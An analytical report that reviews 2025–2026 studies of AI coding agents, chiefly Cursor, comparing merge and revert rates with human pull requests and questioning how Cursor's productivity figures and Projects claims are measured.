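*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 65% of Cursor's 1,541 pull requests, compared with 83% for Codex. Cursor's merge rate was highest for routine work, such as setting up automated checks (94%) and writing documentation (74%). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers only popular Python projects, with data up to November 2025. Those projects merged 291 of Cursor's 541 pull requests, or 54%.

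A project may reject a good pull request because a colleague fixed the bug first or because it doesn't want the feature. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and compared them with people's work from the same period:

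| | Cursor | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 65% | 76% |
| Merged pull requests later reverted | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Typical size, in changed lines | 96 | 52 |
| Pull requests with a suspicious security pattern | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The revert rates are nearly identical, as in the Chicago study. But the sample has only 946 pull requests from Cursor, so Cursor's true rate could be anywhere from roughly a fifth lower than people's to a quarter higher. Kraishan counted reverts by searching the descriptions of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This method may count reverts of other code in that file, and it misses cases where someone rewrote the code without describing the change as a revert.

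The security patterns are pieces of text, such as a password written into the code, and finding one doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit it. Cursor's 1.6% is about nine pull requests.

These studies cover early cloud agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identify Cursor's work by branch names starting with `cursor/`, and those branches probably come mainly from cloud agents. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, when cloud agents often could not yet run a project's tests.

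Other studies have measured how long agents' code lasts, but they don't report results for Cursor separately. Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that developers change agents' code less often than human code, but more of the changes are corrections. Xia and Miller found that agents' code disappears at about the same rate as human code and also needs more correcting. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that these findings depend on how researchers count. For example, if an agent copies an outside library into a project, thousands of lines may go unchanged for years and make the agent's work look very durable.

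### Merges in the autumn of 2026

Amplifying's *Cursor* tracks public pull requests that cloud agents opened after Cursor 3's release. Between 24 August and 18 October 2026, developers merged 72.7% of about 858,000 such pull requests.

This doesn't show that the agents have improved since 2025, when the figure was 65%. The 2025 figure covers only projects with more than 100 stars, where a contributor often has to convince a maintainer to merge the change. Amplifying counts any public repository, including those of people who work alone and merge whatever their agent made. GitHub had no record of a review, by a person or a program, for 93% of the merged pull requests.

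Some developers will have read the code in Cursor, where reading it leaves no such record. Review habits also differ a lot between projects. In a separate sample of repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars, someone other than the author had reviewed 77.8% of the merged pull requests. Reviewed pull requests typically took 110 minutes to merge, compared with 38 minutes for unreviewed ones.

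A merge is decent evidence that the code was good if someone reviewed it carefully first. Without a review, the merge mainly shows that the developer was willing to accept the code.

### Cursor's figures for 2026

In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a second study with Sarkar, covering 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. By Cursor's own count, weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about complex tasks rose by 68%, and those about simple tasks by 22%. The study ended just before Cursor 3 was released, and its message counts don't separate requests for new features from complaints about earlier attempts.

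Cursor also publishes a "productivity index", which begins in the first week of January 2026. Since then, AI edits per developer have nearly tripled and the median pull request has more than doubled in size. Cursor takes this as evidence that developers are shipping more and larger changes. It doesn't define an edit or say how many developers the index covers.

The number of edits can triple without any increase in the software produced. A developer who switches from one model to three with `/best-of-n` gets about three times as many edits per task and throws most of them away. An agent that needs four attempts to pass a test may also make more edits than one that passes immediately. The average number of edits per developer also rises when people who rarely use agents leave, even if nobody else does more. For example, four developers who make 10, 10, 10 and 90 edits average 30, but if two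 of the light users cancel their subscriptions, the average becomes 50.

Larger pull requests are also hard to interpret, because they may contain bigger features, the same features written in more code, or several tasks that developers used to submit separately.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how far activity and finished software can drift apart. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were Copilot, Claude and Codex, not Cursor. These are the estimated effects of using autocompletion, local agents and cloud agents together:

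| Measure | Compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version that developers package for others to use, so it is closer to what customers get. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them. If Cursor's users follow the same pattern, a tripling of edits could come with a fairly modest gain in released software.

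### Thirty per cent more, or six times as many

When Cursor released Projects, Lindh wrote that new users merge 30% more pull requests and that people who primarily use Projects merge six times as many. Lindh doesn't give the baseline, the number of people counted or the period covered. The post appeared on the day the beta opened, so the figures must come from Cursor's own engineers or other early testers.

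People choose whether to use Projects, and their choice depends partly on the kind of work they do. Suppose an engineer who handles migrations merges 60 small pull requests a month, while a colleague who designs new features merges ten. Projects suits migrations well, so only the first engineer adopts it. Projects users would then merge six times as many pull requests as non-users, even if the feature had no effect.

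The 30% may come from comparing the same engineers over time, which would remove this difference between them. But developers tend to start a Project when they have a large piece of work ahead, so they would probably have merged more that month anyway.

Projects also changes how much work a pull request contains. Cursor uses it to spread a migration over hundreds of pull requests. If a developer would once have replaced the shop's date library in 20 pull requests and the coordinator uses 120, the count is six times as high for the same migration.

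Fixing mistakes also adds to the count. In the earlier example, one of the 120 pull requests put summer orders on the wrong day. The repair is another merged pull request, so the team with the bug appears more productive than a team that got it right the first time. Cursor hasn't published revert rates or later bug fixes for Projects, which would help tell these cases apart.

The early testers may really have become much faster. Cursor could test this by giving Projects to a random half of the teams that ask for it, making the others wait two months, and comparing what each group releases and later has to repair.

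### The missing study of parallel agents

No published study appears to isolate the effect of running several agents at once in Cursor. In the test of ParallelPilot by Long and colleagues, developers could run several agents whether or not they had the control panel, so the test measured the panel's effect. Cursor's SQLite experiment compared two systems that both used many agents.

The closest study is *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), which examines how parallel subagents affect results and costs on long programming tasks. It covers Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, each with its own model.

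AI-Radar's *Parallel Coding Agents* summarises an older test called CooperBench, from Stanford and the software company SAP. Two agents working together succeeded 30% less often than one, and with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the drop was 50%. The most common reason was that an agent failed to account for its partner's work. This is a reason not to give two agents closely connected parts of one job, but it has little bearing on unrelated tasks, such as fixing a typo on the login page and investigating a slow database.

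A useful experiment for that developer would randomly assign each day to either one agent or up to four. Researchers would count the features that colleagues accept by the evening, so they wouldn't have to time overlapping tasks. Three months later, they would check how many of those features had needed repair.
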